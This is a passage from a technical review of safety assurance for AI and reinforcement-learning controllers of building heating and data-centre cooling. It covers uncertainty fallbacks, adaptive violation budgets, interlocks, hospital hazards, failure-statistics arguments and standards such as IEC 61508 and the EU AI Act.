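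The controllers ran in different winters, so the researchers fitted a curve of daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each controller and compared the curves between −7 and 5 °C. They repeated the comparison using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the advantage of keeping the house cooler. The last column of the table gives the average percentage of people who would be dissatisfied according to a standard comfort formula.

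| Controller | Energy saving (%) | Saving after allowing for indoor temperature (%) | Predicted dissatisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing control | – | – | 7.6 |
| Model predictive control | 20 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 7.3 | 14.1 |

Accounting for indoor temperature therefore removes about two thirds of the learning controller's saving. Its model was also less accurate than the other controller's, with a validation error of 0.64 °C against 0.41 °C. Some training settings had produced lower errors, but the researchers rejected them because the resulting models greatly underestimated the effect of a simulated hour of full heating. During the trial, the model's value for solar heating turned negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house.

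Both controllers calculated how much electrical power the heat pump should use, but they could not set it directly because the researchers had no access to the heat pump's internal controls. Instead, the controllers sent the thermostat a setpoint equal to the temperature the model predicted for the next hour, rounded to the nearest half degree. The heat pump would use the intended power only if the model correctly predicted how much that power would warm the house. An error in the model therefore changed the command as well as the forecast of its effect.

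The thermostat added another error. The models used the temperature in the return-air duct, but the thermostat used its own coarser sensor in a different place and often switched the heating off before the house had received the planned heat. Predicted dissatisfaction under the learning controller was 10% by the thermostat's sensor and 14% by the duct sensor. A filter that checked the planned power would have checked a plan that the heat pump often did not carry out.

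Failed commands also spoil the training data of a controller that keeps learning. If the connection to the thermostat drops, the records pair a command the thermostat never received with whatever the house did on its own. The researchers recommend reading the setpoint back before learning from a record, which would catch a lost message but not a thermostat that stops early. External failures interrupted the learning controller five times, for a total of about seven days.

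### Eighteen zones in Syracuse

*Scalable Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Building Energy System Control* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in a four-storey commercial building in Syracuse, New York, from 12 January to 22 February 2026. Each of 18 zones had its own learning agent, which set the output of the zone's radiant ceiling panels every 15 minutes. The agents alternated daily with the existing controller. They had trained on a neural network with physical constraints, including one that makes heat flow between neighbouring zones depend on their temperature difference. The researchers report energy savings of 35 to 70%, with a "modest" loss of comfort.

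The model's average error was below 1.4 °C in every zone. That may be good enough for training, but it is large compared with a comfort band. In a band from 20 to 24 °C, a margin of 1.4 °C at each end leaves the controller only 1.2 °C to use. Even that margin would be too small, because many errors exceed the average. If the errors in the worst zone followed a bell curve centred on zero, about a quarter would exceed 2 °C, half the width of the band.

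Errors over a single step are probably smaller. In a test on another building, in Boston, Wang and colleagues fed each prediction into the next, which lets errors build up, and found average errors of 0.31 to 1.18 °C. A filter that starts every prediction from a new reading would avoid most of that build-up, but its predictions would still have the larger errors whenever it had to plan hours ahead for a cold night.

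The agents had no such filter. The only protection in the software was a limit that kept valve commands between 0 and 100%, and there was no automatic backup controller. When communication or execution failed, staff returned the building to its ordinary control by hand, and the researchers left those days out of the energy and comfort results. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what the agents save when everything works, but it also removes the most useful days for judging safety.

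### Why a rough model can control a room well

A Columbia University experiment seems to suggest that differences between the model and the building don't matter much. According to the Building Energy Research Laboratory's *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard trained learning controllers on four EnergyPlus models of the same test house. The models had different insulation and air leakage, and their heat-loss coefficients differed by roughly 30%. All the controllers kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint in simulation and in the real house, even though the real house stored more heat than any of the models assumed.

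This is evidence that ordinary temperature control needs less calibration than engineers often think. A controller can turn up the heat in a cold room without a precise estimate of how fast the room loses warmth. The researchers expect accuracy to matter more for tasks such as shifting electricity use to cheaper hours, where the controller has to predict how long the house will stay warm.

A worst-case guarantee depends on that accuracy too. If the example room's heat-loss coefficient were really 0.13 kW/K, 30% higher than in the model, the 2.5 kW of heating left after the worst draught could hold 20 °C only when it is at least 0.8 °C outside, even with a perfectly working heater. The guarantee down to −5 °C would then be false, although a controller trained on the wrong model would perform as well as before on most days.

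An average weights each condition by how often it occurs, so a freezing night that comes once a winter hardly affects it, whereas a proof of invariance gives that night the same weight as any other. Short trials also tend to miss rare conditions. If a problem arises on one day in a hundred, independently of other days, a 23-day trial has a 79% chance of never encountering it.

### Falling back when the model is uncertain

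One response to a poor model is to stop using it where it is likely to be wrong. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, built a system called CLUE to do this. They had found that more data did not eliminate large errors. They trained a group of neural networks on up to nearly four years of records from a simulated five-zone office. With the most data, 2.1% of predictions over the next 30 days were still wrong by more than 2 °C, or about 15 hours a month. These errors mostly came one after another, so a building's slow response would not absorb them.

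CLUE replaces the neural networks with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts by comparing the present situation with recorded ones. Its output is a most likely temperature and a variance, which is large when few records resemble the present. The planner then works as follows:

1. It generates 1,000 possible sequences of setpoints, like the planner that An and colleagues turned into a decision tree.
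2. It discards every sequence whose first step has an uncertainty above a threshold.
3. It scores the rest on comfort and energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty at later steps, and combines them into one plan, giving better sequences more weight.
4. If it has discarded every sequence, the building's ordinary rule-based controller takes over.

An engineer chooses the largest acceptable error in degrees. The software then searches past data for the uncertainty threshold that best separates errors above that limit from errors below it.

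CLUE's warnings were far from perfect. When Ding and colleagues tested how well it flagged errors above 1 °C, it caught 99.9% of them for Tucson in July, but only about 4% of its warnings were correct. For Pittsburgh in January, 77% of the warnings were correct, but it missed about a third of the large errors. When used for control, CLUE had 12% fewer comfort violations on average than earlier model-based methods, with similar energy use. It needed only seven days of data from the building itself, plus a year from each of several reference buildings. All of these results come from simulation.

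Uncertainty of this kind also can't detect a building that has changed. With the usual formula, the variance at a new situation x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X is the list of recorded situations, k measures how similar two situations are, and K holds the similarities between the records. The temperatures that followed those situations appear nowhere in the formula. If the heater weakens, a familiar winter morning still resembles hundreds of records, so the variance stays low while the prediction is wrong. CLUE adds new readings to its records, which can gradually correct the prediction, but the variance would not rise even if the old and new readings contradicted each other.

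The fallback also needs enough heating capacity to work. A rule-based controller is a good replacement for a planner with bad predictions, but on a −5 °C night it can't make up for a heater that supplies at most 2.4 kW.

### Wider bounds

An engineer can also keep the model and allow for a larger error. If the heater may deliver anything from 80 to 100% of the commanded power, the filter uses 80% when it checks the lower limit and 100% when it checks the upper one. In the earlier case at 20.05 °C, it would command 2.63 kW instead of 2.1 kW. The guarantee is then correct again, but only for outdoor temperatures of 1 °C or higher. Also allowing for a heat-loss coefficient of up to 0.13 kW/K raises that minimum to 5.4 °C, so two ordinary uncertainties are enough to exclude most of the winter from the guarantee.

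Engineers can set a less cautious bound from recorded errors, commonly by using conformal prediction. The engineer runs the model on data that it was not fitted to and sorts the errors by size, smallest first. With 100 errors, the 95th in the list gives a margin that covers 95% of them. The method needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does assume that future errors will resemble the recorded ones. Data collected before the heater wore out would give a margin that is too small, and the engineer could not detect this from the calculation.

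### Adjusting the margin after each violation

Some controllers choose the margin according to what happens in the building. Shi, Salzmann and Jones (2026), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control*, let the owner choose α, the share of time that the temperature may spend outside the comfort limits. A European standard suggests 5%. At every step the controller updates a running number, α_t:

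α_t = α_(t−1) + η(α − v_t)

Here v_t is 1 if the temperature is outside the limits and 0 if it is inside, and η sets how strongly the controller reacts. The planner then uses a conformal margin that covers a fraction 1 − α_t of the recorded errors, or 95% of them if α_t is 0.05. If α_t is 1 or more, there is no margin. A backup controller takes over if α_t falls to zero or below, or if the temperature leaves a much wider range, such as 15 to 30 °C.

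With α at 5% and η at 0.5, each comfortable step raises α_t by 0.025 and each violation lowers it by 0.475. It takes 19 comfortable steps to offset one violation, so violations average one step in twenty. The rule responds to the measured result, so it widens the margin after a violation whether the cause is a worn heater, a new schedule or a badly fitted model. The disadvantage is that this correction happens only after the room has been too cold.

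### What the average guarantee requires

Adding up the updates from the start gives an exact formula for the share of violations after t steps:

average violations = α + (α_0 − α_t)/(ηt)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any building and any model. If α_t never falls below some fixed number, the last term can't stay large as t grows, so the long-run average is at most α.

The backup controller has to keep α_t from falling without limit. Shi and colleagues assume that there is some number of steps, n, after which the backup controller's own share of violations is no more than α, whenever it takes over. They prove that α_t then never drops below −η(1 − α)(n + 1). If α_0 is zero, the average after t steps is at most

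α + (1 − α)(n + 1)/t

Suppose the target is 5%, steps last 15 minutes and the backup controller needs up to a day, or 96 steps. The formula then guarantees a violation rate of at most 11.9% over the first two weeks and 5.3% over the first year, so a long-run guarantee of 5% provides little assurance about the first cold week.

The researchers argue that ordinary building controllers meet the assumption, since designers size heating and cooling equipment to hold the required temperature. This is usually true, and meeting the assumption is much easier than building an accurate model of the whole building. But if the worn heater can't hold 20 °C during a cold month, the backup controller will also break the limit for most of that month, and the proof no longer applies. The rule also depends on the temperature reading, so a biased sensor makes it miscount violations.

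*Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (Shi and Jones, 2025) describes an earlier version with a stronger guarantee and stricter assumptions. This version can keep the average at or below α at every moment from the start. Once the average gets too close to α, the controller must choose a command that keeps the next state within its limits under every disturbance in a known range. The disturbances may follow any pattern and can include a bounded error in the model. The proof requires linear equations, measurements of every quantity in the model, and a precomputed set of states from which a safe command always exists. These conditions are difficult to meet in a building, so the 2026 method replaces them with the backup controller.

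### Tests in simulation and in a lecture hall

Shi and colleagues tried the later method on three simulated buildings during two weeks around the coldest part of the year. With a 5% target for violations, it used less energy than each building's ordinary controller and kept violations just below the target.

| Simulated building | Energy saving (%) | Time outside limits (%) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
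|---|---|---|---|
| House, Brussels | 30.1 | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| School, Copenhagen | 11.2 | 4.2 | 0.88 |
| Five-zone office, Chicago | 27.1 | 4.8 | 0.65 |

The school spent slightly less time outside its limits than the house, but its violation in kelvin-hours was almost thirty times as large. The update rule treats a room that is 0.1 °C too cold the same as one that is 10 °C too cold, so it does not favor the smaller violation.

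The researchers then used the controller in the Polydome, a 600 m² lecture and exam hall for 200 people in Lausanne. The main runs covered 40 days in 2024. In a 19-day run in late spring, while the heat pump switched between heating and cooling, the average violation rate settled at its 2.5% target. In summer, a run with a 5% target used 20.5% less energy than the ordinary controller on days with similar weather, and a run with a 10% target used 24.3% less. The ordinary controller had no violations on the comparison days.

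In another week-long run, the researchers started α_t at 1, which meant no margin. The average stayed above 5% until the end of the run, when it came down to the target. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows early discomfort to be offset by less discomfort later.

### Kelvin-hour budgets

A method from September 2026 counts how far the temperature strays as well as how often. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set a budget, B, for the average violation per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.02 kelvin-hours per step is the same as being 0.08 °C outside the limits on average. The controller keeps a balance, b_t:

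b_t = b_(t−1) + K(B − v_t)

Here v_t is the number of kelvin-hours outside the limits during the step, and K, which the researchers set to 0.25, controls the strength of the response. The balance starts at zero, and the planner keeps a full safety margin inside the comfort limits. As unspent budget accumulates, the planner reduces the margin and may eventually plan outside the limits, up to a fixed cap of 1 °C in the simulations and 0.5 °C in a real house. If violations use up the budget, the planner restores the full margin.

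With a budget of 0.02, each comfortable step loosens the limits by 0.02 °C until they reach the cap. A step spent 1 °C outside the limits tightens them by 0.23 °C. Unlike the earlier rule, this one tightens the limits proportionally more for a deeper violation.

In a simulated house in Brussels, budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced averages of 0.0198 and 0.0496. The results were almost the same with three other types of prediction model, including an RC model and a neural network. This is good evidence that the feedback can compensate for differences between models. With the noisiest sensors and the worst weather forecasts, the larger budget produced an average of 0.043 because the cap stopped the controller from using the whole budget.

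Shi and Jones also ran the controller for three six-day periods in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating. The run with a budget of 0.015 used 0.0145, and the one with a budget of 0.030 used 0.0278, even though someone opened a window, which briefly lowered the temperature. The third run used only 0.0284 of its 0.050 budget because the weather was too mild for the house to get much colder. The weather differed too much between runs to compare their energy use. The method has no separate backup controller, and only experiments support the claim that it keeps to a budget, whereas the earlier method has a theorem.

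Neither kind of average prevents a severe single violation. A target that allows violations for 5% of the year permits 438 hours of them, which could all occur in one stretch and at any temperature. A kelvin-hour budget also counts how far the temperature is outside its limits, but it can still be used up in a single violation. At 0.015 per step, six days allow 8.6 kelvin-hours. That could be 0.06 °C below the lower limit for the whole period, which nobody would notice, or 8.6 °C below it for an hour. Over a year, the same rate allows about 526 kelvin-hours. In a house with a lower limit of 21.5 °C, this is enough for a full day at 0 °C if the temperature stays within its limits for the rest of the year.

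## Assurance for hospitals, data centres and other safety-critical buildings

The air pressure in a tuberculosis patient's room must stay below the corridor's at all times, because a single reversal can carry bacteria out of the room. A limit on the average is not enough here, though it suits comfort in a living room, where a few cold hours do no lasting harm. A physical check can help keep the hospital room safe only if its model includes air pressure, and thermal models often don't.

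### Hazards that a thermal model leaves out

Temperature is the only condition in the example room, but most of the ways a building's mechanical systems can injure people involve something else. The times in this table are rough and assume that no protective device acts.

| Hazard | Quantity to keep within limits | Time to danger | In a room's heat balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation room | Pressure relative to the corridor | Seconds | No |
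| Laboratory exhaust | Speed of air entering the fume hood | Seconds | No |
| Smoke in a fire | Pressure across doors and smoke barriers | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Boiler combustion | Unburnt gas and carbon monoxide | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Refrigerant leak | Concentration in the air | Minutes | No |
| Bacteria in warm water | Water temperature, and time without flow | Days to weeks | No |
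| Frozen coil or pipe | Lowest water temperature | About a minute for a coil, hours for a pipe | Only indirectly |
| Server overheating | Air temperature at the hottest server | Minutes | Only as an average |

A hospital keeps an isolation room at a lower pressure than the corridor so that air leaks in rather than out. Standard 170, the US standard for health-care ventilation, requires a difference of at least 2.5 pascals (Pa), at least 12 air changes an hour, and a permanently installed pressure monitor. Suppose fans extract 600 m³ of air an hour from a 50 m³ room and supply 450 m³. The other 150 m³ must leak in through gaps, and the pressure difference grows with the square of that leakage. If the gaps total 0.03 m², the difference is about 2.7 Pa.

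An AI controller might raise the supply to 525 m³ an hour to cool the room faster. That halves the leakage into the room and cuts the pressure difference to a quarter, about 0.7 Pa. At 650 m³ an hour, air flows out into the corridor. Both commands bring the temperature closer to its target, so a thermal check would pass them. A check for this room needs to calculate the air balance as well as the heat balance. It also needs a fast local controller beneath it, because opening the door changes the pressure within seconds and the check runs only every five minutes.

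A laboratory fume hood protects the person using it by drawing air inwards, typically at about 0.5 m/s, and many hoods may share one exhaust fan. Slowing the fan saves energy but can leave the furthest hood with too little flow. In a fire, fans must instead keep smoke out of stairwells and neighbouring zones. NFPA 92, the US standard for smoke control, sets a minimum design pressure difference of 12.5 Pa across smoke barriers in buildings with sprinklers. Too much pressure is also dangerous because it can stop people opening doors. The standard gives smoke control priority over ordinary automatic control, so an AI controller has to give up control of the fans and dampers when smoke control starts.

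Some hazards arise in equipment that the AI doesn't control. If it turns up the exhaust fans near a boiler room, the lower pressure can pull flue gas containing carbon monoxide back down the chimney and into the room. If it turns off a plant room's ventilation to save energy, leaking refrigerant can build up.

*Legionella*, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, multiply in water between about 20 and 45 °C. British guidance is therefore to store hot water at 60 °C and deliver it to the taps at 50 °C or more. An AI that lowers the tank temperature to 45 °C saves energy without prompting complaints about the showers, but the harm appears weeks later. A model of the tank and pipes could predict the water temperature, but not how many bacteria have grown in a branch pipe that nobody has used for a month.

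Freezing is closer to what a thermal model covers, but a heating coil can reach 0 °C much sooner than a room. At −10 °C outside, with the heater off and no disturbance, the example room takes about 22 hours to cool from 20 °C to 0 °C. If the pump for an air handler's heating coil stops, the fan may keep blowing outdoor air over the coil. If the coil holds 10 kg of water at 10 °C and loses 6 kW, the water reaches 0 °C in about 70 seconds.

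### Why interlocks stay out of the AI's reach

An interlock is a device that forces equipment into a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. A low-temperature thermostat on a coil stops the fan before the water in the coil freezes. A flame detector closes the gas valve within seconds if the burner goes out. Engineers usually wire these devices into the electrical circuit of the fan or valve, so no message on the building's network can keep the fan running or the valve open. By contrast, an AI controller, its safety filter and its fallback controller often share a computer, a network and sensors, so one fault can disable all three.

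IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets rules for this arrangement. An owner can leave the ordinary control system outside the safety case, but that system must then be separate from and independent of the safety systems. However good the control system is, the owner can't claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. An AI that chooses setpoints through the building management system normally falls under these rules.

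A physical check that stops most bad commands before they reach the equipment reduces how often the building depends on its interlocks. Suppose an interlock fails to act one time in 100. If it is needed once in ten years under the old controller, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If it is needed once a month under an AI controller, an accident happens about once in eight years, although the interlock is as reliable as before. Monthly demands are plausible, given how many commands the safety layer on the Korean plant refused. They would also take the interlock outside its rating, because IEC 61508's figures for rarely used protection apply only up to one demand a year.

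Interlocks also have drawbacks. The thermostat protects the coil by stopping the fan, which may leave a hospital ward without ventilation. If a model predicts the cold coil ten minutes earlier, the control system can open the hot-water valve instead. Slow hazards such as *Legionella* may have no interlock, in which case checking the planned water temperatures is one of the main protections available.

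### How quickly a data centre overheats

Among buildings where mistakes are expensive, data centres have some of the longest records of AI control. Meta (2022) warned that experiments on a live data centre are risky because a single miscalculation could cause a power loss. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 20% of high-impact data centre incidents cost more than $1 million.

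Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a server room can store little heat compared with what its servers produce. Suppose a room's servers draw 600 kW, and the air, racks and equipment together store 15 kWh for each degree of warming. If all the cooling stops, the room warms by 40 °C an hour, or 5 °C in seven and a half minutes. The heat balance has the same form as in the example room, but there is far less time to correct a mistake.

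The average also hides conditions at the worst location. Apart from *Legionella* and smoke, a data centre's most pressing limit is the air temperature at the hottest rack's inlet. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a control method that does not assume a uniform temperature and measures compliance at each rack. The review also reports that training a policy on an existing controller's behaviour and correcting the commands it chooses together cut thermal violations far more than adding penalties to the reward did.

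### Google's layers of checks

By August 2018, an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its eight safety mechanisms. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predict the effect of possible actions. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against a list of limits written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits.

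The other mechanisms deal with failures. The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication, and software monitors the plant for violations. If it detects one, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually to avoid sudden changes, and ordinary rules then run the cooling. An operator can leave AI control at any time, and human commands override the AI's.

Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings. Even so, energy use per unit of cooling went from 12% below its historical level at the start to about 30% below after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the checks rejected an action or the system switched to its fallback. Those counts would be better evidence about safety than the savings are, because a check that has never intervened is untested, and daily interventions may mean that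 the checks are compensating for a bad controller.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* separates limits on commands, which software can enforce exactly, from limits on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. The best public evidence on the second kind comes from the 2022 trials in two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the learning agent met the predicted limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers and Trane had to correct those limits. Matching the ordinary controller is a fair standard for comfort, but a limit that protects people needs another safeguard if the agent meets it only most of the time.

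### Two thousand hours in a Chinese data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of such a trial. The researchers ran a policy in two server rooms that handle real traffic for a large Chinese video site. It set the fan speed and water valve of each cooling unit every five minutes. The temperature limit for the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, was 25 °C.

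The policy learned from 15 to 20 months of operating records, without a simulator. Its model has some physics built in. One part predicts the change from the present state to the next, another predicts the reverse change, and training makes the two agree. Requiring this agreement improved the predictions, but it does not enforce an energy balance, so it puts no limit on how wrong a predicted temperature can be.

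The researchers also took other precautions. They tested the policy on a small rig with 22 servers, where it stayed within the temperature limit while two of the competing learning methods exceeded it. In the data centre, the operator let the policy control four cooling units in each room at first, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. They saw no thermal violations over more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The cooling units' energy use fell by 14 to 21% relative to that of the servers. These units use only about 4 to 6% as much energy as the servers, so the saving is roughly 1% of the servers' consumption.

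For most of that time, ordinary controllers still ran some of the cooling and could make up for the policy's mistakes. The main results list only about 79 hours in which the policy controlled every unit in a room, 24 in one room and 55 in the other. Software also averaged each command with the previous four, then sent the result straight to the units. Averaging prevents sudden swings, but a command for full cooling then takes 20 minutes to reach full effect. In the 600 kW room, complete loss of cooling would raise the temperature by about 13 °C in that time. The policy can therefore save energy safely only if faster protection handles such a failure.

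### Simulators, gateways and operators

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that has directly set the supply airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Meta trained it in a physical simulator that includes the building's geometry, materials and equipment, partly to expose it to conditions missing from the records. Fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average. Meta reports that temperatures never left their specified range, but it describes checks only during training and mentions no filter on live commands. The policy sets only the airflow, and the building management system still controls temperature and humidity, which limits the damage a bad command can do.

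Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, describes how Equinix, which runs data centres for other companies, checks its AI model's recommendations. A gateway between the model and the plant rejects any recommendation that would take the data centre outside safe operating limits. It also reports each rejection to the model, which learns to avoid similar recommendations. The company credits the system with saving 900 MWh a year at a Frankfurt site. The feedback is sensible, but over time it makes the number of rejections weaker evidence of safety. A model trained against a particular check will have fewer recommendations rejected whether it has become safer or has only found unsafe commands that the check misses.

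Benitez also says that technicians no longer have time to watch dashboards and that the optimisation needs no direct human action. So an operator's override can't count as protection against a failure that takes seven minutes, because someone has to notice the problem before using it. The override is still useful for slower problems, and Zech and colleagues point out that facility managers need it because they are legally responsible for safety and comfort.

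Zhang and colleagues' system comes closest to the predictive filters described earlier. Several policies propose actions, and a digital twin, a simulator constantly updated from sensor readings, predicts the result of each one. The software moves unsafe actions to the nearest safe value and picks the best action. An engineer may then approve the choice, change it or switch to a cautious policy. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, the researchers report savings of up to 4.09% with no breach of service agreements.

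The same twin trains the policies and checks them, so an error in it can affect both. The paper does give a bound on how far a policy's total reward in the model can differ from its total in reality. Part of that bound is

2γα/(1 − γ)² × R_max

where R_max is the largest reward for one step, γ is the discount on future rewards, and α is the model's largest error anywhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, even an α of 0.01 gives 198 × R_max. The total reward can never exceed 100 × R_max, so the bound says nothing useful until the model is much better than that. It also concerns total reward, and a good total can include a dangerous hour.

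The size of the savings does not show how good the checks are. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would achieve. Savings depend heavily on how wasteful the old controls were.

Many AI servers in newer data centres use liquid cooling, and a leak can put coolant on live electronics, a hazard that no temperature forecast covers. NVIDIA (2026) describes sensing ropes around the racks and detection pans inside them, connected to software that follows preset policies. Depending on the leak's location and how many devices it affects, the software can stop computing work, isolate machines, cut power circuits and close cooling valves. The order of these steps matters because closing a valve stops the cooling as well as the leak. Engineers can work out and test that order in advance,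 which is better than leaving an AI to optimise it during a leak.

### Building an assurance argument

An assurance argument is a written case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a list of hazards and makes a specific claim about each one. "The AI is safe" is too vague to test. "No server in this room draws in air above 27 °C" is specific enough, and the engineer can list everything that has to be true for it to hold. For the 600 kW room, part of the argument might look like this:

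| Assumption | Evidence before use | Monitoring during use | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors are accurate to 0.5 °C | Calibration with a reference thermometer | Comparison with neighbouring sensors | Use the highest reading |
| Servers draw at most 600 kW | Rating of the power supply | Power meters | Start all cooling, then stop some computing work |
| Cooling units can remove 600 kW | Full-load test in hot weather | Air and water temperatures at each unit | Start a standby unit |
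| The model is accurate to 1 °C over five minutes | Records kept out of the fitting, plus a staged cooling failure | Residuals | Switch to the fallback controller |
| The fallback restores cooling within five minutes | Live handovers at high load | A timer that trips if the AI's signals stop | Local controls on each unit take over |

Monitoring is easier in a data centre than in an office, although speed is a difficulty. Power meters directly measure the largest disturbance, which is the servers' heat. In the example room, 0.5 kW of unmeasured heat could mask a sensor's bias, but a data centre has much less unexplained heat.

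The fallback's speed also limits how warm the AI may let the room become. If cooling stops and the fallback takes five minutes to restore it, the room warms by 3.3 °C. With another 0.5 °C for sensor error, the reading has to stay below 23.2 °C to keep the real temperature under 27 °C. An AI that saved energy by running the room at 26 °C would stay within the limit in normal operation, but if cooling failed, the room would exceed 27 °C before the fallback restored it. A faster fallback would let the AI run the room warmer and save more energy.

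A hospital needs a separate argument for each hazard. The claim about isolation rooms depends on airflow and door gaps, so the argument about temperature doesn't support it. Standard 170 allows a hospital to reduce air changes in many unoccupied rooms if it maintains the required pressure relationship. An AI can save energy under that rule if the argument includes a reliable way to tell that the room is empty and evidence that the pressure relationship holds at the lower airflow.

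Testing should move from simulation to limited control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes developing the safety limits in simulation, testing with real control hardware, running in shadow mode and only then taking control in phases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly holds back full deployment until engineers have tested both monitoring and the return to the old controller. In shadow mode, the AI issues commands while the old controller keeps running the building. This can reveal missing data, late answers and absurd commands, but it can't show what the AI's commands would have done. That is a particular weakness in buildings, and Zech and colleagues go further and say that shadow mode doesn't work for HVAC.

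For language-model agents, the evidence is thinner still, since none of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reports sustained operation.

### How many failure-free hours are enough

Trouble-free operation is good evidence, but it takes a very long time to support a claim about rare failures. Suppose dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

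e^(−λT)

To reject a rate of λ or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which requires λT to be at least 3.0. To support a claim of less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the system must run for about 300,000 hours without one. In a single building, this takes 34 years. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

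By the same rule, the 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre support a claim of fewer than about one violation every 670 hours, or four weeks. The 79 hours when the policy controlled every unit support a claim of fewer than only about one every 26 hours. The true rates may be far lower, but the trial was too short to show it. Even three years without a failure in one building would support only a claim of fewer than about one failure a year.

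A company with 100 similar buildings could collect 300,000 hours in about four months. But the buildings would have to be alike in every way that affects safety, the hours would have to include extreme weather, and the software couldn't change. An update to the AI model restarts the count, unless the engineer can show that it doesn't affect the hazard. Simulated hours are much easier to collect, but they test only the failures that the simulator can represent.

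The claim is easier to demonstrate when it is divided among independent layers. Suppose an engineer shows that the AI and its filter create a dangerous condition less than once in 10,000 hours, and that a separate interlock fails less than one time in ten. Together they meet the target of one in 100,000 hours. Showing the first with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten buildings can accumulate in four months. Showing the second with the same confidence takes 29 successful tests in a row. The confidence that both hold is then at least 90%.

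Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the filter and the interlock read the same sensor, one bad reading can defeat both, and the combined failure rate may be no lower than the sensor's. This is a reason to give the interlock its own sensor and wiring. Physical analysis helps by proving that whole classes of command can't cause harm under stated assumptions, so testing can concentrate on those assumptions.

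### Rules on AI in safety functions

The target of one failure in 100,000 hours is the upper limit in IEC 61508 for the lowest of four safety integrity levels, when a safety function works continuously or often. Each higher level is ten times stricter. Demonstrating the next level would take about 340 years of failure-free operation in one building, which is why the standard also relies on requirements for design, review and independent assessment. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI for fault correction in software at the three higher levels.

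ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on functional safety and AI but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function, from AI that makes decisions within that function to AI that is fully separate from it. A controller that chooses setpoints beneath an interlock falls between these, because it isn't part of the safety function but can increase the demands on it. ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements.

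The EU AI Act regulates by function too. It has no single category for buildings, although Zech and colleagues write that it classifies building AI as low-risk. A controller that only adjusts comfort in an office would not normally be high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires a third party to assess, such as a gas appliance.

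The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Deciding whether this includes cooling optimisation in a data centre could therefore need careful legal analysis, especially if its failure could defeat the remaining protection. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow effective human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but it doesn't require a physical model or a mathematical proof. As adopted in 2024, it applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
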